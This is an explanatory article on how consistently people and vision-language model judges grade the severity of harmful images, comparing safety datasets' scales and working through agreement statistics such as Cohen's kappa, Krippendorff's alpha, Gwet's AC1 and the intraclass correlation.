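# Agreement on harm severity labels for images: how consistently people and vision-language models grade unsafe pictures

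## What a graded harm label for an image is, and what it means for it to be reliable

A harm severity label is a grade that a person or an AI model gives an image for how harmful it is. Many safety datasets and moderation systems mark images only as safe or unsafe. Others use an ordered scale, such as none, minor, moderate and severe, and each step is a severity tier. Developers use the grades to clean training data and to decide what a filter should block. A grade is reliable to the extent that another rater, or the same rater grading the image again, would give the same grade.

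Two raters could follow the same guidelines and still grade a photograph differently. Suppose the photograph shows a crowd in a city square, where several people look angry and have their fists in the air, but nobody touches anybody. The raters use the guidelines for BeaverTails-V, a dataset of images with questions and answers about them, which *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training safer models. The guidelines give raised fists without contact as an example of minor violence, so the first rater writes "minor". The second rater notices placards and a party leader on a stage. The guidelines also have a category for politically sensitive material, under which a political event can count as moderate even when the image encourages no violence, so the second rater writes "moderate".

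Both raters looked carefully, and each can cite a line in the guidelines that supports their grade. One graded how violent the scene was, and the other graded how sensitive the event was. Telling raters to grade only violence would probably resolve this disagreement, but the causes of many others are harder to find.

### What the grades are for

A graded harm label lets each user choose the cut-off between safe and unsafe images, whereas a safe/unsafe label sets one cut-off for everyone. For example, a company building a children's app might drop everything rated minor or above, while a news archive might block only the severe tier. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) note in *LLAVAGUARD* that the right threshold depends on whether the user cares more about catching every unsafe image or about keeping harmless ones.

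Graded harm labels are commonly used to check training data and to test image generators. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against a written safety policy, has been used for both. In ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million training photographs, it placed about 105,000 images in some harm category and rated about 20,000 unsafe, or 1.5% of the collection. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 11,000 images from roughly 1,100 prompts written to slip past input filters, and LlavaGuard found violations in about 20% of the images. Both percentages would change if the line between "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe" moved.

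Graded labels are also used to train models. Ji and colleagues used theirs to train Beaver-Guard-V, a guard model that screens questions and answers and returns a severity tier along with its verdict. They had found that annotators attend to different aspects of the same image, and they introduced the tiers partly to reduce the resulting inconsistency. Tiers don't obviously have this effect, since a four-step scale gives raters three boundaries to disagree about instead of the one in a two-way label. But a rater who is unsure about a mild image no longer has to call it either harmless or unsafe, and a disagreement of one tier may matter little.

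### Who assigns them

Policy raters are people trained to label content by a written safety policy. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) used 225 of them for a benchmark of 8,187 images paired with text. All were full-time corporate employees with more than two years of experience in similar work. They practised on 170 samples before the main task, and the researchers revised the guidelines where this revealed ambiguities.

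Crowd raters come from the public and work from brief instructions. For the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Their main analysis covers 637 raters. Each completed a tutorial and then judged around 50 AI-generated images with the prompts that had produced them, which took 37 minutes on average. Five policy raters had already labelled each image for an earlier project, so each has both kinds of judgement. Policy raters decide whether an image breaks a rule, whereas Rastogi and colleagues asked the crowd raters how harmful they found it.

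A VLM judge is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, used as a rater. LlavaGuard is a typical example. It receives an image and a policy of nine harm categories, each listing what an image should not contain and what it may contain. It returns a rating, a category and a short written rationale. A user can rewrite the policy, for instance to permit everything in the weapons and drugs category, and the model should then change its rating to match. VLM judges are appealing because they are fast. The smaller of the two LlavaGuard models takes 0.075 seconds per image, so one graphics processor could rate all of ImageNet in a little over a day.

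Some datasets are labelled mostly without human graders. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used automated judges to label 1.5 million items and people to audit samples of the result.

### Five scales that do not line up

| Dataset | Steps on the scale | What the rater judges | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | safe, minor, moderate, severe | image; separately, a question with its answer | experts, for the images |
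| LlavaGuard | generally safe, barely safe, moderately unsafe, highly unsafe | image | human experts |
| VLSU | safe, borderline, unsafe, with a "not sure" option | image, text, and the two together | one of the researchers for images, policy raters for the rest |
| DIVE | five points from "not at all" to "completely" harmful, with an "unsure" option | image with its prompt | crowd raters |
| SafeAtlas-VL | safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed, unsafe core | image, image with request, or reply | automated judges |

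The middle grades of two harm scales can mean different things. In BeaverTails-V, "moderate" means more harm than "minor". In VLSU, "borderline" means that content touches on a harm category without malicious intent, often in an educational or informative setting. The grade also determines how AI assistants should respond, since they should refuse unsafe requests but answer borderline ones with care. A question about the history of a war, sent with a harrowing photograph from it, may be borderline even if the photograph alone counts as unsafe.

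To assign the five SafeAtlas-VL levels to requests and replies, Wang and colleagues ran three automated judges. One judge has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, which makes 12 possible combinations. The researchers sorted these combinations into five levels, using labelled examples from two earlier datasets to see how often each combination went with unsafe content. The top and bottom levels require all three judges to agree. The level therefore reflects how likely an item is to be unsafe and how much the judges disagree about it, rather than how much harm it would do. A trivial but unmistakable breach can be labelled "unsafe core" while a grave but ambiguous one is placed in a middle level.

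LlavaGuard's human annotators used four ratings because Helff and colleagues expected mistakes on the extreme images to matter more, but the model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

Scores from commercial services can also be mistaken for severity grades. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a filtering service the company offers to developers, describes a score between 0 and 1 for every harm category. In its example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 is the model's confidence that the image contains any violence, though a developer might read it as "very violent". A bloodless scuffle in plain view could in principle score as high as a battle. Severity enters only through the separate category for graphic detail.

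### An image, an image with text, or a reply

Wang and colleagues distinguish three judging tasks by what the rater sees. In the first, the rater sees only the image, *I*. In the second, the rater sees the image and a user's request, (*I*, *q*), and judges whether the request is unsafe given the image. In the third, the rater also sees an assistant's answer, (*I*, *q*, *a*), and grades the answer.

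An image and its accompanying text can each be graded safe while the pair is graded unsafe. Palaskar and colleagues give the example of an ordinary photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is harmful by itself, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. The image, the text and the pair each get one of three grades, which allows 27 combinations, but the researchers found only 17 in practice. For example, no pair with clearly unsafe text was graded safe or borderline.

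The same is true of the crowd photograph. On its own, it might be graded minor. If a user attaches the question "How do I get these people to attack the police?", the request is plainly unsafe, though the picture hasn't changed. If the assistant declines and explains why, the reply is safe.

Published labels often don't separate these tasks. Ji and colleagues use the same four words for images and for question-and-answer pairs, so "moderate" in BeaverTails-V can describe a photograph or an exchange about it. They also score replies from −3 to 3, where more negative scores mean greater harm and a bare refusal gets 0. Image scales have no equivalent of the positive scores, the highest of which go to refusals that reason with the user and offer guidance.

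DIVE belongs to the second task. Its raters saw the prompt first and had to click to reveal the image, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the prompt's effect from the image's. VLSU is the trickiest case because it does contain separate grades for images. A single member of the research team assigned those grades, while policy raters graded the text and the pairs. With only one grade per image to work from, VLSU provides no measure of how reliably people grade pictures alone, however closely the policy raters agree about pairs.

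### Reliability and validity

Researchers usually study reliability through inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same label to the same item. They often correct this measure for chance with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha. Reliability also depends on whether a single rater gives the same item the same label each time.

Suppose a rater is torn about the crowd photograph and labels it "minor" 70% of the time and "moderate" the other 30%. If she rates it twice, far enough apart to have forgotten her first answer, her two labels will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two raters who are both torn in this way will also match each other 58% of the time. Their standards are identical, so all of their disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. If instead one rater always writes "minor" and another always writes "moderate", they will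 never agree, even though each is perfectly consistent over time.

These cases need different remedies. Extra ratings give a steadier estimate of the 70/30 split when a rater wavers, but they don't reconcile two people with fixed and different standards. That disagreement needs either a clearer definition of the tier or a label that keeps both answers. A researcher who has one grade from each of two raters cannot tell which situation produced the mismatch without showing the same images to the same people again. Attention checks cannot distinguish the two situations either. Rastogi and colleagues mixed five plainly harmless items into each rater's batch, including a photo of an Irish dog, but a rater could pass all five and still waver over the fists.

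Software can also be inconsistent over time. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. An image that was allowed before an upgrade might be blocked afterward at the same threshold.

Measured reliability also depends on which images are chosen. To build DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured items on which earlier raters had disagreed. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues had two models label each image and discarded those on which the models disagreed. Raters will look less reliable on a collection chosen for disagreement than on one filtered for agreement, even if their skill and scale are the same.

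Validity is separate from reliability. A label is valid to the extent that it measures the harm it is supposed to measure, and raters can agree with one another and all be wrong. As an extreme example, OpenAI's service supports some categories, including hate, for text only, and gives them a score of 0 when a developer submits an image without accompanying text. A hateful poster submitted this way always gets 0 for hate, so the score is perfectly repeatable but doesn't depend on what the poster shows.

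With human raters, the gap between consistent labels and actual harm is usually subtler. LlavaGuard's default policy forbids images that promote alcohol, and Helff and colleagues print a rationale in which a picture of a person holding a bottle counts as a violation. A well-trained team could apply that rule very consistently, but their agreement would not show whether the rule is right to treat the picture as harmful. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues similarly argue that developers tend to rely on predefined categories of harm, while people judging AI-generated images also bring personal, social and cultural views of harm.

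A harm label can record how harmful raters find an image themselves or how harmful they think other people would find it. Rastogi and colleagues asked every crowd rater both questions. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average of 0.85 for themselves and 1.24 for others, and women gave 1.08 and 1.33.

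## How agreement on ordered labels is calculated

Suppose two raters grade the harm in the same 100 images as none, minor, moderate or severe. They see the images without any accompanying text. The table shows how often each combination of grades occurs. The numbers are invented.

| Rater A (rows), Rater B (columns) | None | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
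| Minor | 5 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 24 |
| Moderate | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 19 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 45 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 100 |

Both raters gave the same grade to the images on the diagonal. There are 40 + 12 + 10 + 9 = 71 of them, so raw agreement is 71%. The raters differed by one tier on each of the other 29.

It is hard to tell whether this is a good result, because standard formulas applied to the whole table give values from 0.58 to 0.91, and the figure for the images in the middle of the scale is only 0.26.

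### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. If two people labeled images without looking at them, each choosing "none" 90% of the time and "minor" 10% of the time, they would match on 82% of the images.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters have labelled the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives the formula as

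κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, multiply the two raters' shares for each tier and add up the results. Here that is 0.46 × 0.45 + 0.24 × 0.24 + 0.19 × 0.19 + 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.314. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) = 0.58, which means the raters achieved 58% of the agreement that was available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

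"Chance" in this formula means that two people use each tier as often as the real raters did but assign grades to images at random. Real raters don't work like that, so Pₑ is a baseline for comparison, not an estimate of how often anyone guessed.

### Giving credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa treats the tiers as unordered names. A split between minor and moderate counts exactly as much as a split between none and severe. Weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with distance:

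κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of tiers between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a disagreement of three tiers is penalized nine times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

In the worked table, the average observed penalty is 0.29 with both linear and quadratic weights, because all 29 disagreements are one tier wide and 1² = 1. The expected penalty is 1.12 with linear weights and 2.21 with quadratic weights, so the linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.29/1.12 = 0.74 and the quadratic one is 1 − 0.29/2.21 = 0.87. The quadratic kappa is higher for the same ratings because raters who labeled images without seeing them would often put the same image at opposite ends of the scale, and squaring increases the penalty for those disagreements.

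The appropriate weights depend on how the grades will be used. Quadratic weights suit a researcher who wants to rank images from harmless to severe. They are much less suitable for a children's app that blocks everything rated moderate or worse, because a disagreement between minor and moderate then determines whether a child sees the image.

For the app, it makes more sense to merge the tiers into "moderate or worse" and "the rest" before calculating agreement. Both raters put 63 images below this line and 24 above it, and they split on the other 13. Agreement is 87%, chance agreement is 57.6%, and kappa is 0.69. Kappa is 0.78 if the line instead separates none from the other tiers, and 0.75 if it separates severe from the others. The linear weighted kappa of 0.74 is an average of these three kappas, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at its line, so it doesn't show that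 kappa is lowest at the boundary between minor and moderate.

### More raters and missing grades

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For each image, it takes the share of all possible pairs of raters who agree. If five people grade an image and three say minor while two say moderate, four of the ten pairs match, so the image scores 0.4. With m raters, of whom nⱼ choose tier j, the general formula is

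Pᵢ = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

The average of these scores over all images replaces Pₒ. Chance agreement is calculated from the overall share of each tier across all raters. Every image needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different images. The calculation again treats the tiers as unordered. Fleiss' kappa for the worked table is 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with ordered or unordered labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

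α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same image. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two grades, whichever images they came from. In the worked table, Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two grades drawn at random, without replacement, from all 200.

Calculating alpha also requires choosing how to measure the distance between two grades. If every mismatch counts as 1, alpha is 0.58. If the tiers are numbered 0 to 3 and the distance is the squared difference, which is called interval alpha, it is 0.87. The choice also affects alpha in real data. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rated 12 items, with seven of the 48 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 when the labels are treated as unordered, 0.82 with ordinal distances and 0.85 with interval distances.

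Ordinal alpha, the version meant for ranked tiers, measures the distance between two tiers by how many grades lie between their midpoints. In the worked table, none and minor have the most grades, 91 and 48 of the 200, so they are (91 + 48)/2 = 69.5 apart. Moderate and severe, with 38 and 23, are only 30.5 apart. These distances are squared, so a disagreement between none and minor counts about five times as much as one between moderate and severe. Few safety teams would choose that weighting. It barely affects the overall alpha here, which is 0.86, but it could matter in a collection where almost everything is harmless. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, objects that such weights depend on the sample and have no straightforward interpretation.

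Alpha and Cohen's kappa can also differ for two raters with unordered labels and no missing labels, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent in that case. Suppose one rater calls all 100 images minor and another calls them all moderate. Under Cohen's formula, chance agreement is zero because the raters share no tier, so kappa is 0. Alpha pools their grades into an even mix of minor and moderate, so two grades drawn at random would match about half the time. These raters never match, so alpha is −0.99. The difference is negligible when the raters use each tier at similar rates, as in the worked table, but it grows when one rater is much stricter than the other.

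### Gwet's coefficients and the intraclass correlation

Gwet developed AC1, for unordered labels, and AC2, for weighted ones, because he thought kappa and alpha overestimate chance agreement when one label dominates. His coefficients keep the form (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with partial credit for near misses included in Pₒ for AC2, but change the second term:

Pₑ = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

Here q is the number of tiers, πₖ is the share of grades in tier k, and T is the sum of the agreement weights over every pair of tiers. A matching pair has a weight of 1, and a near miss has a partial weight. Expected agreement is highest when raters use all the tiers equally, as they would if grading at random. It falls as grades concentrate in one tier, whereas kappa's chance term rises. On the worked table, AC1 is 0.62 and AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.91.

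The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the tiers as numbers and measures the share of the total variation in grades that comes from differences between images, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Numbering the tiers 0 to 3 gives an ICC of 0.87, the same as the quadratic weighted kappa. The two match because they are equivalent, according to a 1973 proof noted in *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022). Both assume that the step from none to minor is as large as the step from moderate to severe, which a written policy seldom establishes.

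James distinguishes several versions of the ICC by how the study used its raters. The one-way version, ICC(1), fits crowd studies in which different people grade each image. ICC(2) is for a fixed panel that represents a wider population of raters, and it measures whether they give the same grades. ICC(3) concerns only the raters in the study and measures consistency. If one rater always graded exactly one tier above the other, ICC(3) would be a perfect 1 even though the two never gave the same grade.

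| Measure | Raters | Uses the order of the tiers | Allows missing grades | Worked table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | pairs | no | by skipping incomplete pairs | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | no | 0.58 |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more | no | no | 0.58 |
| Linear weighted kappa | two | yes | no | 0.74 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | two | yes | no | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | two or more | no | yes | 0.58 |
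| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | two or more | yes | yes | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | no | yes | 0.62 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | two or more | yes | yes | 0.91 |
| Intraclass correlation | two or more | as numbers | yes | 0.87 |

### The images in the middle

Both raters graded 35 of the 100 images as either minor or moderate. They gave the same grade to 22 of these, or 63%. Because this subset has only two grades and both are common, raters who graded without seeing the images would agree 50% of the time, so kappa is only 0.26.

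The 0.87 and the 0.26 are compatible because they measure different things. The quadratic figure, 0.87, shows that the raters can sort the whole collection from harmless to severe. Much of that agreement comes from the 49 images that both raters placed at the same end of the scale, 40 as none and 9 as severe. The 0.26 shows that they can hardly tell minor from moderate. A study that reported only the 0.87 would make its minor and moderate labels look more reliable than they are.

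The 0.26 is imprecise because it comes from only 35 images. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.58. The selection also relied on the raters' own grades, excluding every image that either rater had graded none or severe. Two new raters might grade some of the 35 images outside the middle tiers, so a better test would choose borderline images using somebody else's grades. Even so, low agreement on these images is expected if raters place the threshold between the two middle tiers in slightly different places.

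### How the choice of images moves the figure

Changing the images can change a coefficient as much as changing the raters. If a researcher adds 50 holiday snapshots and 50 graphic execution photographs to the worked example, and both raters correctly label the snapshots "none" and the execution photographs "severe", kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.78 and quadratic weighted kappa from 0.87 to 0.96. Both coefficients rise even though the raters' labels for the original 100 images are the same as before.

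A sample of disputed images, such as DIVE, has the opposite effect.

In an extreme case, annotators in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) scored language model outputs from 0 to 10. For the coherence of the models' justifications, alpha was −0.04, apparently worse than chance, yet 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other and the average gap was 0.46. The outputs varied so little in quality that the annotators had almost no differences to agree on. AC2 was at least 0.65 for every criterion they scored.

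Harm ratings show the same effect. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had people use a five-point scale to grade AI models' replies to adversarial prompts, half of which included images. The grades are for the replies, so they don't show how well people agree about pictures.

| Model whose replies people graded | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 | Grades of "not at all harmful" |
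|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% |

Raters agreed exactly on Claude's replies far more often than on Pixtral's, but alpha for Claude was only about half as high. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap between Claude's alpha and its AC2 to disagreements of a single step. That explains the high AC2, but an ordinal alpha should also be higher when disagreements are small. The narrow spread of the grades for Claude's replies probably explains the low alpha better. A large share of harmless replies isn't enough by itself to produce a low alpha, since GPT-4o had the same share and a very high alpha. But raters called 9% of GPT-4o's replies very or extremely harmful, compared with 4% of Claude's, and having more clearly harmful replies makes a high alpha easier to reach.

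Kappa can also be low when a category is rare, even if raw agreement is high. In the worked table, the raters both call nine of the 100 images severe, both call 86 not severe, and split on five. Their raw agreement on severity is 95%, and kappa is 0.75. In a milder set of 100 images, they might agree that one is severe and 94 are not, and again split on five. Raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would fall to 0.26.

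Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox and recommend AC1 instead of kappa. AC1 is about 0.95 in the milder collection. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that with two raters and two labels, the paradox tends to appear once one label covers more than 60% of cases. In moderation data, such as LlavaGuard's ratings of ImageNet, one label usually covers far more than that.

But the low kappa partly reflects a real drop in agreement on the label "severe". The two raters use that label seven times between them in the milder collection, and only two of those labels match, or 29%. In the original collection, 18 of 23 match, or 78%. AC1 doesn't show this drop, which matters to anyone who relies on the severe label. It therefore makes sense to report how often raters agree on the rare tier alongside any overall coefficient.

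Gwet describes a second paradox, in which kappa can be higher when raters have different standards. Suppose two pairs of raters sort 100 images into harmful and harmless, and each pair agrees on 60. In the first pair, one rater flags 60 images as harmful and the other flags 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, they flag 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair disagree much more about how common harm is, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises kappa for the same 60% agreement.

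### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Many papers describe their coefficient with a word, usually from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. It labels kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, agreement in the worked table is "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending on the weights, and "fair" for the images in the middle. The unweighted kappa of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.71, so sampling error alone could move it from "moderate" to "substantial".

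*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares these bands with a version by Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" rather than "substantial", and points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. The bands also don't carry over to other coefficients, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says of Gwet's AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so its agreement would count as "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1.

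Kappa also depends on the number of tiers. Suppose two raters each choose the correct label 85% of the time, all labels are equally common, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the wrong labels. Their kappa would be 0.49 with two labels and 0.64 with four. Agreement on a four-tier scale could therefore be described as stronger than agreement on a safe/unsafe label, even when the raters are equally accurate.

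In his work on content analysis, Krippendorff recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, but he based them on how the data would be used in later research, where correlations between hand-coded variables tend to disappear if the coding is less reliable than that. He also argues that the standard should be stricter where a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences. For harm labels, a team could accept a lower alpha when estimating the overall share of violent images in a dataset than when deciding which individual pictures to report to the police.

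### The reliability of an average

All the figures so far describe how well a single rater's grade matches another's. Many datasets publish the average of several grades, which is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rating, measured by the ICC, and k is the number of ratings in the average. The reasoning is simple. The variation in grades consists of real differences between images, V, and error, E, so r = V / (V + E). Averaging k independent ratings leaves V alone and shrinks the error to E/k. Replacing E with E/k and rearranging gives the formula.

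Averaging the two raters' ratings would raise the reliability for the whole worked table from 0.87 to 0.93. For the images in the middle, where r is 0.26, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 12 raters per image.

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on a task unrelated to harm, in which people rated how similar two words are. The original dataset had 353 word pairs and 13 raters. The reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of all 13. The researchers then had the word pairs rated again, twice, and compared the two new sets. Alpha between the sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for 13-person averages. The formula closely predicted how alpha rose with the number of ratings averaged, even when they gave it only two ratings per word pair.

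The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that the extra raters and images resemble the ones already measured. If everyone mistakes stage blood for a real wound, the shared error looks like a real property of the image, and averaging makes the wrong grade more stable. If half the raters always say minor and the other half always say moderate, the average of many ratings will reliably land midway between the two tiers, a grade that no rater gave.

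The formula applies to means, not majority votes. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for votes, so researchers who publish the majority tier would have to estimate its reliability another way, for example by collecting the ratings twice and comparing the two sets of majority labels. They advise reporting the reliability of both single and aggregated ratings. The single-rating figure describes the labelling process. The aggregated figure describes the data people will use and limits how closely any model's scores can correlate with those labels.

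### What a study must report

A study should say whether the raters saw and judged an image alone, an image with its text, or a model's reply. It should describe the scale and how the researchers chose the items, including any filtering for agreement or disagreement, and give the share of grades in each tier. It should also say how many people graded each item and whether the same people graded all of them. If the raters discussed their answers, the researchers should calculate the coefficient from the grades given before the discussion, because later grades are no longer independent.

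Krippendorff's alpha can be 0.58 or 0.87 on the worked table, depending on the distance function, so the study has to state which one it used. It also has to state the weights for a weighted kappa or AC2, and the version of an ICC. It should report raw agreement as well, and agreement at any severity threshold that triggers an action.

Each coefficient also needs a confidence interval, and the study should state whether it applies only to the observers who took part or also to a larger pool of possible observers. Gwet analysed the four-observer example that Krippendorff used, where alpha was 0.74. The standard error was 0.146 for those four observers alone and 0.195 when they were treated as a sample from a larger pool. Most users of a safety dataset need the larger figure, because they want to know how other people would have graded the images.

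With two raters, it is best to publish the full table of grades. In the worked example, sixteen counts were enough to calculate every coefficient and to reveal the weak agreement on the middle grades, which the headline figures did not show. With more raters, the equivalent is to release each person's grades under an anonymous identifier.

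## Trained annotators and professional analysts: agreement in dataset and casework studies

Trained teams agree well on clear cases but much less on cases near the middle of a severity scale. In most studies of such teams, several people learn one written policy and grade the same items separately, and researchers compare the grades. This measures how consistently the team applies its policy, not whether people with different training, or none, would give the same grades.

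### Three graders per pair in VLSU

VLSU is the largest of these studies to use a graded scale, but its agreement figures are for images paired with text, not images alone. Three policy raters graded 92.4% of its 8,187 image-text pairs, and two graded the rest. Palaskar and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.806 and raw agreement of 0.869 for the whole dataset. The alpha is just above the 0.80 minimum that Krippendorff recommends for relying on data.

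The paper doesn't state the distance function, but it was probably the one for unordered labels. About 27% of the pairs were ultimately graded safe, 40% borderline and 33% unsafe, so two grades drawn at random would match about 34% of the time. Correcting the observed agreement of 0.869 for chance gives (0.869 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.80, almost exactly the published alpha.

Agreement varies widely with the kind of pair. These are nine of the 17 combinations:

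| Image | Text | Image and text together | Raw agreement on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| borderline | safe | borderline | 0.945 |
| safe | safe | safe | 0.937 |
| unsafe | safe | borderline | 0.932 |
| safe | safe | unsafe | 0.825 |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.789 |
| safe | unsafe | unsafe | 0.645 |
| safe | borderline | borderline | 0.619 |
| borderline | borderline | borderline | 0.608 |
| borderline | borderline | unsafe | 0.541 |

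The low agreement figures correspond to even lower rates of unanimity, because an item on which three graders split two to one still scores 0.33, as one of the three pairs matches. If every item had three graders and a majority, an agreement of 0.608 would mean that the graders were unanimous on about 41% of the all-borderline items. For the all-safe items, the share would be about 91%.

Two graders who chose evenly at random among the four options (safe, borderline, unsafe and "not sure") would match 1 time in 4, so the lowest agreement in the table is about twice the chance rate. Palaskar and colleagues give the chance rate as 1 in 16, which makes the lowest agreement look nearly nine times as high as chance. Their figure is the probability that both graders would choose one particular option, such as "safe". It should be multiplied by four because the graders could match on any of the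 options.

Graders don't seem to find the borderline grade hard to apply in itself. Among pairs that ended up borderline, they agreed in 93% of comparisons when the text was safe, but in only 61% when the text was borderline too. Agreement was also low, at 0.645, when unsafe text came with a safe image. Unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe, so the graders presumably disagreed about whether the text was unsafe. Much of the disagreement in VLSU may therefore come from how graders read the text.

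The published figures are also inconsistent, because averaging the agreement for all 17 combinations, weighted by number of comparisons, gives 0.78 instead of 0.869. The corresponding alpha would be about 0.67, the lowest value at which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions. Palaskar and colleagues don't explain the gap. The breakdown contains 28,367 comparisons, but the stated number of graders per item would produce about 23,300, so the breakdown may include items excluded from the final dataset. Alternatively, the overall figures may also count the grades for text alone.

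### Four tiers for generated images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight annotators grade 1,500 AI-generated images, with four votes per image. The annotators graded each image separately for five harms as safe, mild, moderate or extreme. They had written instructions to consider both how graphic the image was and whether it seemed intended to depict or promote the harm.

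The table shows agreement for each harm across all 1,500 images. The other columns cover only the 250 images the researchers generated to represent that harm.

| Harm | Fleiss' kappa, all images | Graded mild | Harmful if mild counts | Harmful if mild doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 0.85 | 4.0% | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 9.2% | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 11.6% | 34.5% | 22.9% |
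| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 11.6% | 43.6% | 32.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 18.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |

Fleiss' kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, so a weighted coefficient might be higher. But even the high kappas don't establish that annotators can tell neighbouring tiers apart, because most of the images lacked the harm in question. For self-harm, around 94% of images ended up labelled safe. With that distribution, a kappa of 0.80 implies that annotators matched in roughly 98% of comparisons, mostly by agreeing that the picture showed no self-harm. If all the mismatches fell on the other 6% of images, annotators would have disagreed in more than a third of the comparisons there. The real rate is probably lower, because some mismatches must have fallen on images that ended up labelled safe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each tier, which would show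 how well annotators distinguished them.

Agreement was lower for hate speech and stereotypes, where a grade can depend on knowing what a symbol or scene refers to. In one image of a rally with British flags, the flags alone don't make it hateful, but the annotators disagreed about whether the rest of the scene implied hostility to some group. All eight annotators were of Greek cultural background. British annotators might have recognised the kind of rally more easily, or they might have split along political lines. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that explicit content is unambiguous enough for a small, culturally uniform group to label adequately, but this argument is much more convincing for gore than for a rally.

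The share of hate speech images counted as harmful is 46.0% if the mild tier counts as unsafe and 27.6% if it doesn't. For violence, the same choice changes the share by only four percentage points. The rate is therefore least certain for hate speech, the harm on which annotators agreed least.

The study's guidelines also give "mild" an unusual meaning, reserving it for images whose connection to the harm "requires interpretation". For hate speech, that includes coded symbols that aren't immediately obvious. These can be vicious to people who recognise them, so the tier partly reflects how obvious the harm is rather than how serious it is.

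Some mild labels may also come from averaging, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues took the final label from the mean of the votes. Two votes for safe and two for moderate would average to mild. Publishing the individual votes would show how many of the 46 mild images in the hate speech group were labeled this way.

### A comparison with safe/unsafe labels

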